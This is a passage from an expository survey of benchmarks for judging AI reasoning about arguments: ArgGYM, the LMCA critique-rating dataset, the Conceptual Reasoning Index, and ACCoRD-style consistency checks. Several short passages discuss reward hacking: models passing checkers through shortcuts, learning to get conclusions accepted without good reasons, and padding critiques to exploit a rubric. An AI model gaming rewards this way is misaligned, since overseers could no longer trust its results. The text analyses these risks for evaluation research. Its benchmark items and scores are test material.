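All the tests with computed answers take the attacks as given. In the Newcomb graph, argument *c* is that the choice is evidence of what the predictor did. It is defeated by argument *d*, that evidence about something you can't affect is no reason to act. If we replace *d* with "The predictor has an unpleasant voice" and keep the attack on *c*, the graph is unchanged and every semantics gives the same result as before. A model that calls *c* rejected is still marked correct, and one that objects that the predictor's voice is irrelevant is marked wrong. The tests therefore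 don't assess whether *d* is a good objection to *c*, which is most of what the two schools of decision theory disagree about.

The tests therefore measure how well a model follows the rules of a calculus, not how well it judges whether an attack is any good. This is also true of ASPIC+ problems, although they give arguments some internal structure. Most claims in ArgGYM's theories have names like "gv9" and "au0", so they have no content to judge.

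A defender of these puzzles could reply that judging a debate requires keeping track of it. GPT-4o made a real mistake when it failed to count Bob's accusation, and a model that misses an unanswered objection to a simple claim about a train would probably miss one in a philosophical discussion too. I think this is right, and it makes a low score more informative than a high one. Solving the puzzles doesn't ensure that a model can judge long arguments reliably, but failing them when they are clearly worded makes it unlikely that it can.

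Across 12 model configurations, Deveci and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.82 between success on ArgGYM and success on δ-NLI. In δ-NLI, models judge whether a new piece of information strengthens or weakens an everyday inference, which does require some judgment of content. But stronger models tend to be better at most things, which alone could explain the correlation. ArgGYM's correlation with another test of reasoning with exceptions was −0.38.

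*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) collects 46 tasks from 33 existing datasets, including finding claims and premises, identifying attacks, spotting fallacies and rating the quality of arguments. Rating quality seems to be the hardest for models. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 on it and 0.60 on extracting arguments and the relations between them, and larger models improved less on it than on the other skills. The ratings come from people, who often disagree about quality, so some of this gap may be noise in the labels.

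### Training on computed answers

A program can check the answers, so these problems could also be used for reinforcement learning. The reward would be exact, and the supply of problems would be practically unlimited. The main question is what a model would learn from training on them.

Language models can learn to compute answers from an argument graph. In *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained small models to imitate worked solutions of 60,000 graphs with 6 to 25 arguments. On new graphs of the same sizes, Qwen2.5-7B found the exact grounded extension 97% of the time, up from 31% before training. GPT-4o, without this training, found it 54% of the time. Typical mistakes were adding an attack that wasn't in the graph, losing a label assigned earlier and stopping too soon. On graphs with 26 to 35 arguments, the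 trained model averaged 85% when its training solutions included the reason for each step and 68% when they gave only the answers.

An ordinary program already computes the grounded extension perfectly and with much less compute. Training a language model to compute it is useful for conceptual questions only if the skill transfers to other tasks.

Deveci and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3.5 4B with ArgGYM's checker as the reward. Success on new problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%, and the gain was almost as large on problems more complex than those used in training. The gains were much smaller on 13 outside tests. Accuracy rose by 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points on two tests that state their rules and exceptions explicitly, and by 2.0 points on δ-NLI, partly because the trained model more often gave a readable answer. The model didn't improve on Belief-R, which tests whether a model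 withdraws a conclusion when it should in light of new evidence. It almost never did so before or after training. This was a single training run on one small model, so a larger experiment might find larger gains.

Success at changing a theory to reach a requested result rose from 24.4% to 80.0%, while success at analysing a theory rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%. The larger gain calls for caution, because a solution can add rules that nothing in the theory suggests are true. In one problem, the claim "au0" is justified, and the task is to make its opposite justified instead. The reference solution adds two such rules, both strict and both starting from an existing premise, "gv9". One makes gv9 imply the opposite of au0, and the other switches off a rule that the argument for au0 needs.

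This is legitimate as an exercise in formal search, but the same move would let a model game a reward for getting its own conclusions accepted. A model that practised this on thousands of problems might become better at getting a conclusion accepted without becoming better at finding good reasons for it. We don't know whether that habit would show up in ordinary prose. Developers could leave out these tasks and train only on analysis, though the gains there were smaller.

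An exact reward can also reinforce shortcuts. A model can answer every chain correctly by checking whether the number of witnesses is odd or even, and it can satisfy the checker in *DeFAb* by exempting a single penguin. Better problem design can remove some shortcuts, and Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez are developing problems in which an exception must also cover the other penguins. They plan to compare training on repairs that pass the checker with training on repairs that fail it, but have not yet run the experiment.

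There seems to be no direct evidence that training on computed argument graphs makes a model better at judging real arguments. In the nearest result, Ajjour and colleagues trained Mistral-22b first to extract arguments and their relations from text, and then to rate arguments as low, medium or high in quality. It scored 0.552, compared with 0.554 when they trained it on the ratings alone. This doesn't settle the question, because extracting arguments differs from computing which ones stand. A better experiment would be to train a model on the graphs and check whether its ratings of real critiques moved closer to those of careful human readers.

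## Expert ratings of critiques: the LMCA dataset

Benchmarks computed from argument graphs take every attack as given, so they can't show whether a model recognises a bad objection. The Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset tests this directly. It contains texts that argue for a view, called positions, and critiques that argue against them. Experts have rated how good each critique is. A model rates the same critiques, and its score depends on how closely its ratings match the experts' ratings.

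Cooper and colleagues described the first main version of the dataset in a September 2025 paper. It had 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. The positions came mostly from books, blogs, magazines and online forums, and covered subjects such as ethics, politics, philosophy of mind, decision theory and AI safety. The version released in August 2026 is larger and uses a different score.

Rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes on average. Some took over half an hour, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the announcement of an early release. Language models wrote about half of the critiques in the 2025 version. To find difficult critiques, the researchers had models write a large number, had their best model judges rate them, and picked many on which the judges disagreed. They also added some that the judges rated highly, rightly or wrongly.

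### Two theses, one better supported than the other

The project rests on two theses. The first is that arguments about conceptual questions are easier to evaluate than conclusions, especially in context, and sometimes when raters consider one aspect at a time. Alice and Bob's exchange about utilitarianism illustrated this. The second is that evaluating arguments helps people reach conclusions.

Cooper and colleagues find it hard to justify the first thesis theoretically, so they appeal to experience. They observe that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but that the two sides often agree on which arguments are important, and that textbooks mostly teach arguments. For the second thesis, they note that people typically weigh arguments when forming a view on a philosophical topic.

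That is fairly weak support. The shortage of settled debates helps the first thesis but makes the second harder to defend, because philosophers have been evaluating arguments for a very long time without converging. A defender could reply that arguments have at least eliminated the worse versions of each view, as the stopped clock example ruled out one definition of knowledge. LMCA can't show whether the objection or the reply is right.

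### The rubric

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down what the critique means |
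| Dead weight | What share of the critique adds nothing to its argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

In Dung's theory, one argument either attacks another or doesn't. The LMCA rubric instead measures an attack by how much it should lower the confidence of a reader who had found the position convincing. Suppose someone argues that X and Y are independent, that each has a 50% chance of being true, and that either would make Z true, so Z has a 75% chance. A critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about one third, because without X the chance of Z falls by a third, from 75% to 50%. If the critique makes X half as likely, its strength is 0.5. The product of centrality and strength is about 0.17, so the critique refutes roughly a sixth of the position.

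The researchers use only this product to compare raters or score models. The split between centrality and strength is often arbitrary, because it depends on which claim the rater takes the critique to attack. For example, a critic might object that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails a criterion that the critic calls extremely important. Suppose approval voting does fail the criterion, but the criterion doesn't matter much. One rater might take the target to be the claim that approval voting meets all the important criteria, and give a centrality of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1. Another might take the target to be the claim that it meets this particular criterion, and give 0.1 and 0.9. Their centrality ratings differ by 0.8, but both raters put the damage at 0.09.

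Under other rating rules, a critique gains no strength by saying that most philosophers disagree with the position, or by merely complaining that the position doesn't justify its claims. A critique should get a very low score if it refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of the position. Raters also give little credit for points that are "priced in", meaning that they are compatible with the position and already known to anyone who would write it.

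Adding a failed objection to a good critique lowers its correctness but normally leaves the product of strength and centrality unchanged. A critique with nine bad arguments and one good one gets the same product as the good argument alone. The product is a sensible measure of how much a critique weakens a position, but it would be a poor incentive for a model that writes critiques.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

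One position in the dataset claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", that is, a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to the position, both premises are descriptive. The first is about what someone believes, and the second is about whether her beliefs are true.

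One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts rated it 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. Premise 1 is only about what someone believes, and it could be true even if nobody ought to do anything. Another critique is that premise 2 is the disguised moral claim, since it implies that if Aunt Dahlia thinks people ought to do something, they ought to do it. The same experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

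The two critiques open with the same words and reach the same conclusion, so a rater who judged them by their conclusion or tone would score them alike. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 overall, with 1.0 for centrality, 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. In its reasoning, it noted that premise 1 describes a belief, which is why the critique fails, but still wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content".

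This was one of Opus 4's largest errors on the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues consider it a fairly typical kind of failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking much. Worked examples in the prompt could make models reason more thoroughly, which prevented some of these failures.

The experts' ratings contain a small oddity too. Two of the three gave the bad critique a correctness of 0, which under the rubric means every statement in it is wrong. But it begins by correctly saying that the argument is logically valid. The good critique begins the same way and got full marks for correctness.

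### Two ways to score a model

The 2025 paper uses two measures, and lower is better on both. The *weighted pairwise ranking error* compares critiques of the same position. For each pair, the loss is 0 if the model's overall ratings put the two critiques in the same order as the expert's. If the order is wrong, the loss is the difference between the expert's two ratings, so misordering two critiques that the expert rated similarly adds little to the error. If the model rates them equally, the loss is half that difference. The paper averages the losses over the pairs for each position and then over positions.

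Emery Cooper, the main rater, gave the bad Aunt Dahlia critique 0 and the good one 1. Suppose there were also a third critique, which she rated 0.2, and that a model gave the bad critique 0.9, the good one 0.95 and the third 0.3. The model correctly ranks the good critique above the other two, so those pairs add nothing to the error. It wrongly ranks the bad critique above the third, which adds 0.2. The error for the position is 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.07. This is a low error, even though the model gave 0.9 to a critique that Cooper rated 0.

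The *custom weighted loss* does penalise this. If Δ is the difference between the expert's value and the model's, ignoring its sign, the loss for one critique is:

0.5 Δoverall + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δclarity + 0.1 Δcorrectness + 0.05 Δdead weight + 0.05 Δsingle issue

If the expert rates a critique's clarity below 0.5, the loss is just 0.5 Δoverall + 0.5 Δclarity, because the other ratings of an unintelligible critique don't mean much.

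Opus 4's ratings of the bad Aunt Dahlia critique differ from Emery Cooper's by 0.9 on the overall rating, 0.9 on the product and 1.0 on correctness, and match hers on the rest. Its loss is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73.

The table shows some of the 2025 results. The margins of error are about 0.02 for the ranking error and 0.01 to 0.02 for the custom loss.

| Model | Ranking error | Custom loss |
|---|---|---|
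| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.279 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.174 | 0.358 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | not given |

Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ordered critiques no better than chance, yet it had a lower custom loss than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ordered them much better. This is probably due to how high each model's ratings were in general. The experts' average overall rating was only a little above 0.3, so a model that rates every critique fairly low will be roughly right without evaluating the arguments. Cooper and colleagues report that only a few frontier models had a lower mean squared error on the overall rating than a program that always gave the dataset's average. The ranking error avoids this problem, but it can't use positions with only one critique, and in 2025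 few positions had a good mixture of strong and weak critiques.

### How much the experts agree

To check the ratings, four people rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions, a fifth rated 43 of them and a sixth rated 23. The raters first worked without seeing one another's ratings, then discussed their disagreements in writing and in two meetings totalling seven to eight hours. They were told to change a rating only because of a point about the critique itself, not simply because others disagreed.

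The researchers measured how far each rater was from the average of everyone's final ratings, using the custom loss as the distance.

| Ratings | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Individual raters, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual raters, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The "after" figures somewhat overstate agreement, because each rater's own ratings are part of the average. People who discuss something for eight hours may also converge for reasons other than the arguments. But Emery Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before the discussion, without seeing the others', and this reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. So a good part of the initial disagreement seems to have come from carelessness or misreading. If the ratings were mostly a matter of taste, rereading the critiques on her own shouldn't have brought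 her so much closer to the other raters.

In the wider dataset, Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper both rated 209 critiques. His ratings differed from her first ratings by 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. So in 2025 the best model was worse than a second expert, but not by a huge amount.

Most of the large disagreements in the test set shrank to 0.3 or less after discussion. Three stayed large.

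In one, the raters interpreted the text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible.

Another critique was of the position that a lack of money doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with one whose government removes their legs at birth. Both live with the same constraint, so it would be odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. Emery Cooper rated this critique 0.35 overall, and three other raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.

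The last dispute was about whether the position already accounted for the critique's point. The position was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique replied that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Someone who proposes compulsory relocation presumably knows that it restricts choice, but may not have given this enough weight. The overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

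These disputes matter more because the dataset relies heavily on one person. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the 2025 ranking scored models against her ratings alone. For the critique about freedom, a model that agreed with the other three raters would have scored lower. The August 2026 version averages the ratings when several people have rated a critique. But it has 2,140 ratings for 1,461 critiques, so more than half of the critiques must have only one rating.

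The four people who rated the whole test set also co-wrote the paper. Their agreement shows that a small group can apply the rubric consistently, but not that other philosophers would apply it in the same way. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have given different results.

### How conclusions get back in

The most serious objection to LMCA is that rating an argument can require taking a side on its conclusion. Suppose the position is that you should one-box because one-boxers end up rich, and the critique is that evidence about something you can't affect is no reason to act. To rate the critique's strength, a rater has to decide how far it refutes the argument, which is close to deciding Newcomb's problem. As with the base scores of an ArgLLM, causal and evidential decision theorists could give very different numbers while both following the rubric.

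Cooper and colleagues recognise this problem. They give the example of a position that rests entirely on the view that one should one-box, and a critique that simply denies that view. Raters then have to decide the issue themselves when they score the critique's strength and correctness. Arguments that appeal to intuition raise a similar difficulty, since people tend to find examples compelling when they support conclusions those people already accept. The raters tried to consider what others would find intuitive, but they acknowledge that their own intuitions influenced the ratings.

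In practice, though, this caused much less disagreement among the raters than interpretation did. They often disagreed about what a position was trying to show, which changes how central a critique is. Sometimes they disagreed about how much background knowledge to assume. For example, one position argues that selecting a deaf embryo in fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it is bad for some particular person, which many people find intuitive but which faces well-known objections. A rater who has those objections in mind will score the critique lower than one who doesn't.

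Cooper and colleagues see this as partly confirming their claim that arguments are easier to evaluate in context, because a longer position text would have made clear what to assume. That seems right for the fertility example, but more context wouldn't obviously have helped with the critique about freedom. Nor would it help much with a critique that depends on the central disagreement in decision theory. The first thesis therefore looks well supported for judging whether an objection is relevant, clear and free of mistakes, but less so for judging how much it should change someone's mind on a question that divides experts.

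A more practical worry is that a model could score well by recognising from the style who wrote a critique. In the 2025 version, the model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong. The raters couldn't see the source either, apart from some early ratings, but it was often obvious to them when a language model had written the text, which might have affected their ratings as well as the models'.

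### The August 2026 release and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that the LMCA score in the newer version is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Adding 0.1 to every rating doesn't change the correlation, so a model that is equally overgenerous to every critique no longer scores worse for it. But the correlation also compares critiques of different positions, so a model can still raise its score by recognising the kinds of text that tend to be weak.

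Because the experts' own ratings contain noise, the researchers estimate that even the best possible rater would score only about 85. A score well above that would be suspicious, because the model might have learned to imitate the raters' quirks. The dataset is available only on request, which should make it harder for the ratings to leak into training data.

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues launched in August 2026. ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's answers are logically consistent with one another, counts for 20%. The other 20% comes from DTBench, a set of questions on decision theory. Random guessing scores 0 on the index. The estimated ceiling is about 91, based on ceilings of 85 for LMCA and 100 for each of the other two (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91).

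As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would begin to saturate about a year later. In the 2025 results, the models' ranking matched their general ability quite closely. The match was less exact in 2026, when Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks but not on this index. This may mean that the index measures something that general benchmarks don't, although the comparison is complicated for Fable 5 because the researchers used Opus 5's answers where Fable 5 refused to answer.

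DTBench has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 without. All are multiple-choice, and most concern situations like Newcomb's problem, in which an agent faces a reliable predictor or copies of itself. A question about what evidential decision theory recommends can have a correct answer even if nobody knows whether to follow that theory. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and Emery Cooper checked them all. Guessing gets 40% of the 407 right, according to Epoch AI, and Fable 5 got 98%, so this part of the index has little room left to distinguish the best models. The other 130 questions show which theory a model's choices agree with, and don't count towards the score.

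Results on those 130 questions give a reason to be wary of a model's own verdicts, because its view of Newcomb's problem can apparently change as a side effect of training for something else. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to be cautious with money and other resources, using 12 descriptions of a cautious character. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, agreement with evidential decision theory fell from 63% to an average of 53%, and agreement with causal decision theory rose from 46% to 53%. (An answer can agree with both theories or neither.) Training the same model to *seek* risk produced a similar shift, so caution may not be the cause. The changes in the largest model were within the noise.

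The ability to judge arguments seems to have been more stable, at least in Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-31B, the two models for which Dhoot and colleagues report LMCA results. The custom loss stayed within the original model's margin of error after each of the 12 versions of the training. It did get worse on both models after training on an unrelated personality, so the test can detect some damage. The researchers wrote their own rating prompt, so these losses aren't comparable with those in the 2025 paper.

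### Does longer reasoning help?

The 2025 finding that "thinking" made little difference to models' ratings applies only to the additional benefit of the long reasoning that developers train models to do, because the prompt already told every model to reason step by step. With this long reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Both changes were small compared with the margins of error.

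More recent evidence is a little more favourable to reasoning. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, by the LMCA team, compared ratings that models gave immediately with ratings they gave after writing out their reasoning. Reasoning reduced ranking error from 0.065 to 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 0.108 to 0.100 for Qwen 3.6-27B, a smaller open model.

This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because it compares some reasoning with none. The evaluation was also small, and the researchers averaged eight immediate ratings from Opus 4.8 but only three reasoned ones. But reasoning reduced Opus 4.8's error by about a quarter, so the 2025 finding isn't good evidence that current models gain nothing from thinking about a philosophical argument. The index doesn't help with this question because it runs every model at its maximum effort.

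### Grading new critiques

A model that judges critiques well may not write good ones. Having experts rate every new critique would be slow, so Cooper and colleagues use the existing ratings to grade them:

1. They choose a position that already has, say, three rated critiques.
2. One model writes a fourth critique of it.
3. A second model receives the rubric and the three earlier critiques with their ratings, and rates the new one.

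They report that this gives fairly accurate ratings, and they hope to add a measure of writing ability to the index.

The examples should help because they show the grader how the experts judged objections to the same position. If a grader has seen that the complaint about premise 1 got 0 and the complaint about premise 2 got 1, it is less likely to overrate another critique that blames premise 1. The examples presumably help less when a new critique makes a point unlike any of theirs, and those may be the critiques we most want to evaluate.

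Models also tend to overrate bad critiques written by models. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examines critiques that the expert rated 0.1 or lower. Without examples or special training, Qwen 3.6-27B rated 29% of the 58 model-written ones at 0.9 or higher, compared with 10% of the 42 human-written ones. The gap may partly reflect how the dataset was built, since some of the model-written critiques were included because they had fooled other judges. A fluent, confident style could also be misleading the model.

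Fine-tuning Qwen on the expert ratings helped a lot. Qwen rated each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, and was trained to put most of its probability on digits near the expert's rating. Afterwards, it gave none of those 100 bad critiques a rating of 0.9 or more. On critiques of positions outside the training set, it closed about half the gap between the original model and Opus 4.8. On one of the five data splits, longer training reduced the ranking error from 0.111 to 0.053.

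The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't just memorised the original phrasing. This partly addresses the worry about style, but the model may still rely on cues that survive rewording, such as how specific a critique is or how many points it makes. These cues may often correlate with quality, but a model could produce them without a good argument.

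The researchers suggest using such a judge as a reward for training models to write critiques, and they expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. The rubric could allow one form of it. If the reward were the product of strength and centrality, a model could list every objection it could think of, because failed objections would not lower the reward. The overall rating accounts for errors and padding, but only if the judge notices them.

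## Consistency checks on a model's beliefs: ACCoRD and its relatives

A consistency check needs no expert opinion about the subject, whereas rating a critique for LMCA takes an expert several minutes. Researchers ask a model several logically related questions and test whether its answers are consistent with each other. Cooper and colleagues built ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), a consistency check for conceptual questions, as the second part of their Conceptual Reasoning Index.

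### What a contradiction proves

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 to A, the claim that one-boxing is rational in Newcomb's problem. Another instance of the same model gives 0.4 to "A and B", where B is the claim that most philosophers will be one-boxers by 2050. Whenever "A and B" is true, A is true too, so A must be at least as probable as "A and B". At least one of the numbers is therefore wrong, whatever the right choice is in Newcomb's problem.

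The classic way to show that this is a real fault is to treat the probabilities as prices. A ticket on a claim pays $1 if the claim is true. Suppose a trader buys a ticket on A from the model for 30 cents and sells it one on "A and B" for 40 cents. If both claims are true, the payouts cancel. If only A is true, the trader collects another dollar, and if A is false, neither ticket pays. The trader gains at least 10 cents in every case. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is open to a Dutch book exactly when no probability distribution fits all of them (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026, *Dutch Books for Language Models*).

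The model's answers are also less accurate than they could have been. The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Replacing both answers with 0.35 lowers the total error in every possible case:

| What is true | Error with 0.3 and 0.4 | Error with 0.35 and 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.850 | 0.845 |
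| A but not B | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| Not A | 0.250 | 0.245 |

This holds in general. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an earlier theorem to show that moving inconsistent probabilities to the nearest consistent ones always reduces the squared error. So even without knowing the truth, we can know that a model should have answered differently. But the check doesn't reveal which answer was at fault, and the improvement may be tiny. If A and B are both true, 0.35 is nearly as bad as the original answers.

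### From chess engines to philosophy

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed using such checks on AI systems in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They tried three tasks where people are poor judges of the answers, and found contradictions in all three. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4's forecasts of sports records moved up and down over the years, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. The researchers could find these errors without knowing the best chess move, the future record or the right bail decision.

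Paleka and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to forecasting in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. If a model gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning the same US presidential election, a trader can profit by betting against both. They generated related questions automatically and measured how much a trader could gain from the model's answers. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores. This is some of the best evidence that consistency can serve as a proxy for accuracy before outcomes are known.

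The answers to conceptual questions may never become known. ACCoRD contains close to 14,000 consistency constraints of 18 types. A language model generated them, and an automated pipeline checked them. Each constraint applies either to the probabilities a model gives, as in the example above, or to its preference orderings. For example, a model that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X has no consistent ordering of the three.

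Cooper and colleagues checked and approved 567 of the constraints by hand, about 4%, and only these count towards the index. This step matters because a constraint is a claim about logic and can be wrong. Suppose a plausible generated constraint requires "causal decision theory is correct" to be no more probable than "one should take both boxes". Argument *e* in the Newcomb graph, that the player might be the predictor's simulation, could still give a causal decision theorist a reason to take one box. A model that took this into account might violate the constraint because it reasoned better than whoever wrote the constraint.

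In August 2026 the best models were well below ACCoRD's maximum score of 100, and Cooper and colleagues were very uncertain when models would reach it. Even a modest score may be too high if the model declined to answer difficult questions. GPT-4, for instance, refused to fully answer 18% of the items, so its score is based on incomplete data.

### How often models break the rules of probability

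*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of check. *Extensionality* requires a model to give an event the same probability however the question describes it. *Monotonicity* requires the model to give a broad event at least as high a probability as any narrower event within it. *Normalization* requires certain probabilities to add up to an exact total, such as 1 for a claim and its negation.

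Models can do well on one check and badly on a closely related one. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models broke the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than A in 0% to 10% of cases. On another monotonicity test, which checks whether a probability moves in the right direction as the size of a cause changes, they failed 28% to 33% of the time. Perhaps the rule about "A and B" appears more often in their training data, since breaking it is a textbook fallacy.

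In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested normalization on 160 items, each with three possible labels, only one of which was correct. In one set, for example, a sentence could entail, contradict or be neutral towards another. They asked separately whether a label applied and whether it did not, so the two probabilities should sum to 1. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the sums were off by 0.064 on average. Random variation, measured by repeating the same questions, could explain only about a fifth of this error.

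For Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, the result depended on how the researchers measured its beliefs. When the model wrote down its probabilities, the average miss was 0.122. When the researchers used the probability that its next word would be "yes", the average miss was 0.293, and the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Anyone who reports a model's consistency therefore has to choose which kind of probability to treat as its belief.

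Andrews and Sarkar combine many such rules into one measure. They asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return the next day would fall in various ranges. They then computed the largest profit that a trader could guarantee per dollar staked:

profit = the maximum over bets *b* of the minimum over outcomes *ω* of Σ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢ(*ω*) − *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the model's probability for event *i*, *M*ᵢ(*ω*) is 1 if that event happens in outcome *ω* and 0 otherwise, and *b*ᵢ is the amount bet on the event, negative if the bet is against it. The absolute values of the bets add up to at most 1.

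In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the combined range. The two parts sum to 0.7833, so a trader can profit by buying bets on both parts and selling a bet on the whole. With a third of a dollar on each bet, the guaranteed profit is (0.8167 − 0.7833) ÷ 3, or about 0.011. They prove that this profit equals the distance to the nearest consistent set of answers, which means that at least one of the three probabilities has to change by 0.011 or more to make them consistent.

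The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Models that were more consistent were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although accuracy varied far less than consistency. The measure doesn't depend on outcomes, and the researchers also applied it to returns on a single day up to ten years ahead.

Most of GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency was not due to chance, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. Wording had a larger effect. Adding a note that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" greatly increased the inconsistency, and even a remark about having had coffee that morning increased it somewhat. Asking about all 14 ranges in one prompt almost eliminated the inconsistency. A model given related questions together can make its numbers match, so asking separate instances, as ACCoRD does, is the harder test.

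A more capable model isn't necessarily more consistent. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that smaller models were more likely than larger ones to give a broad claim a higher probability than a specific claim that implies it. The paper cautions that this doesn't make the larger models worse reasoners overall.

### One model, several points of view

Dragonevskiy gives a simple proof that perfect prediction of human text can produce inconsistent answers, so inconsistency needn't come from confused reasoning. Suppose one-boxers and two-boxers write equal amounts about Newcomb's problem, but two-boxers write three quarters of the technical texts and one-boxers write three quarters of the informal ones. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give "take both boxes" a probability of 0.75 when the question is technical and 0.25 when it is informal. Both probabilities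 correctly predict what an author would write, but they can't both be the model's opinion. More text of the same kind wouldn't remove the inconsistency, because training never compares the two answers.

Preferences may work in a similar way. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied seven models on four tasks. A mixture of consistent orderings often explained the models' circular preferences better than a single ordering with random errors.

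If a model gets a low ACCoRD score because it switches between causal and evidential decision theory, averaging its answers gives a value near 0.5, which neither school believes. A developer would learn more by finding out which wordings lead the model to use each theory, and then examining the arguments for each. Until then, the low score is still a good reason not to rely on any single answer.

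### Mapping a whole body of views

Most of these checks involve only a few answers at a time. In *Theorie dialektischer Strukturen* (2010), the philosopher Gregor Betz developed a way to test a whole set of views at once. A dialectical structure is a map of a debate, made up of sentences and the deductive arguments that connect them. A position assigns "true" or "false" to the sentences. It is coherent if it never makes all of an argument's premises true and its conclusion false, and never makes a sentence and its negation both true.

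A position, unlike an extension in Dung's theory, covers what someone believes about each sentence. Someone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument can remain coherent by rejecting one of its premises.

For a small map, take Newcomb's problem and a second game. Two exact copies of a player sit in separate rooms, and each must either keep $1 or give the other copy $10. Because they are copies, they will make the same choice. The map has three sentences:

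- *C*: Only what a choice causes can count for or against it.
- *B*: In Newcomb's problem, the player should take both boxes.
- *K*: In the game with a copy, the player should keep the $1.

It also has two arguments, from *C* to *B* and from *C* to *K*, which treat the facts of each game as given. There are eight ways to assign truth values to three sentences:

| *C* | *B* | *K* | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
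| True | True | True | Yes |
| True | True | False | No, violates the argument for *K* |
| True | False | True | No, violates the argument for *B* |
| True | False | False | No, violates both |
| False | True | True | Yes |
| False | True | False | Yes |
| False | False | True | Yes |
| False | False | False | Yes |

Five positions are coherent. Betz defines a sentence's degree of justification as the share of coherent positions that make it true. Here *B* and *K* each get 3/5 and *C* gets 1/5. But these fractions depend on what is in the map. *C* scores low because it has two controversial consequences and nobody has added an argument in its favour.

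The map is more useful for finding out what a view commits someone to. A player who would give the copy $10 rejects *K*. That leaves two coherent positions, and *C* is false in both. So this player has to reject *C*, even if that principle was their reason for taking both boxes. They can still take both boxes, but they need another reason.

The same map also constrains probabilities. Every coherent position that makes *C* true also makes *B* and *K* true, so neither *B* nor *K* can be less probable than *C*. A model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to *C* and 0.3 to *K* has made a mistake somewhere.

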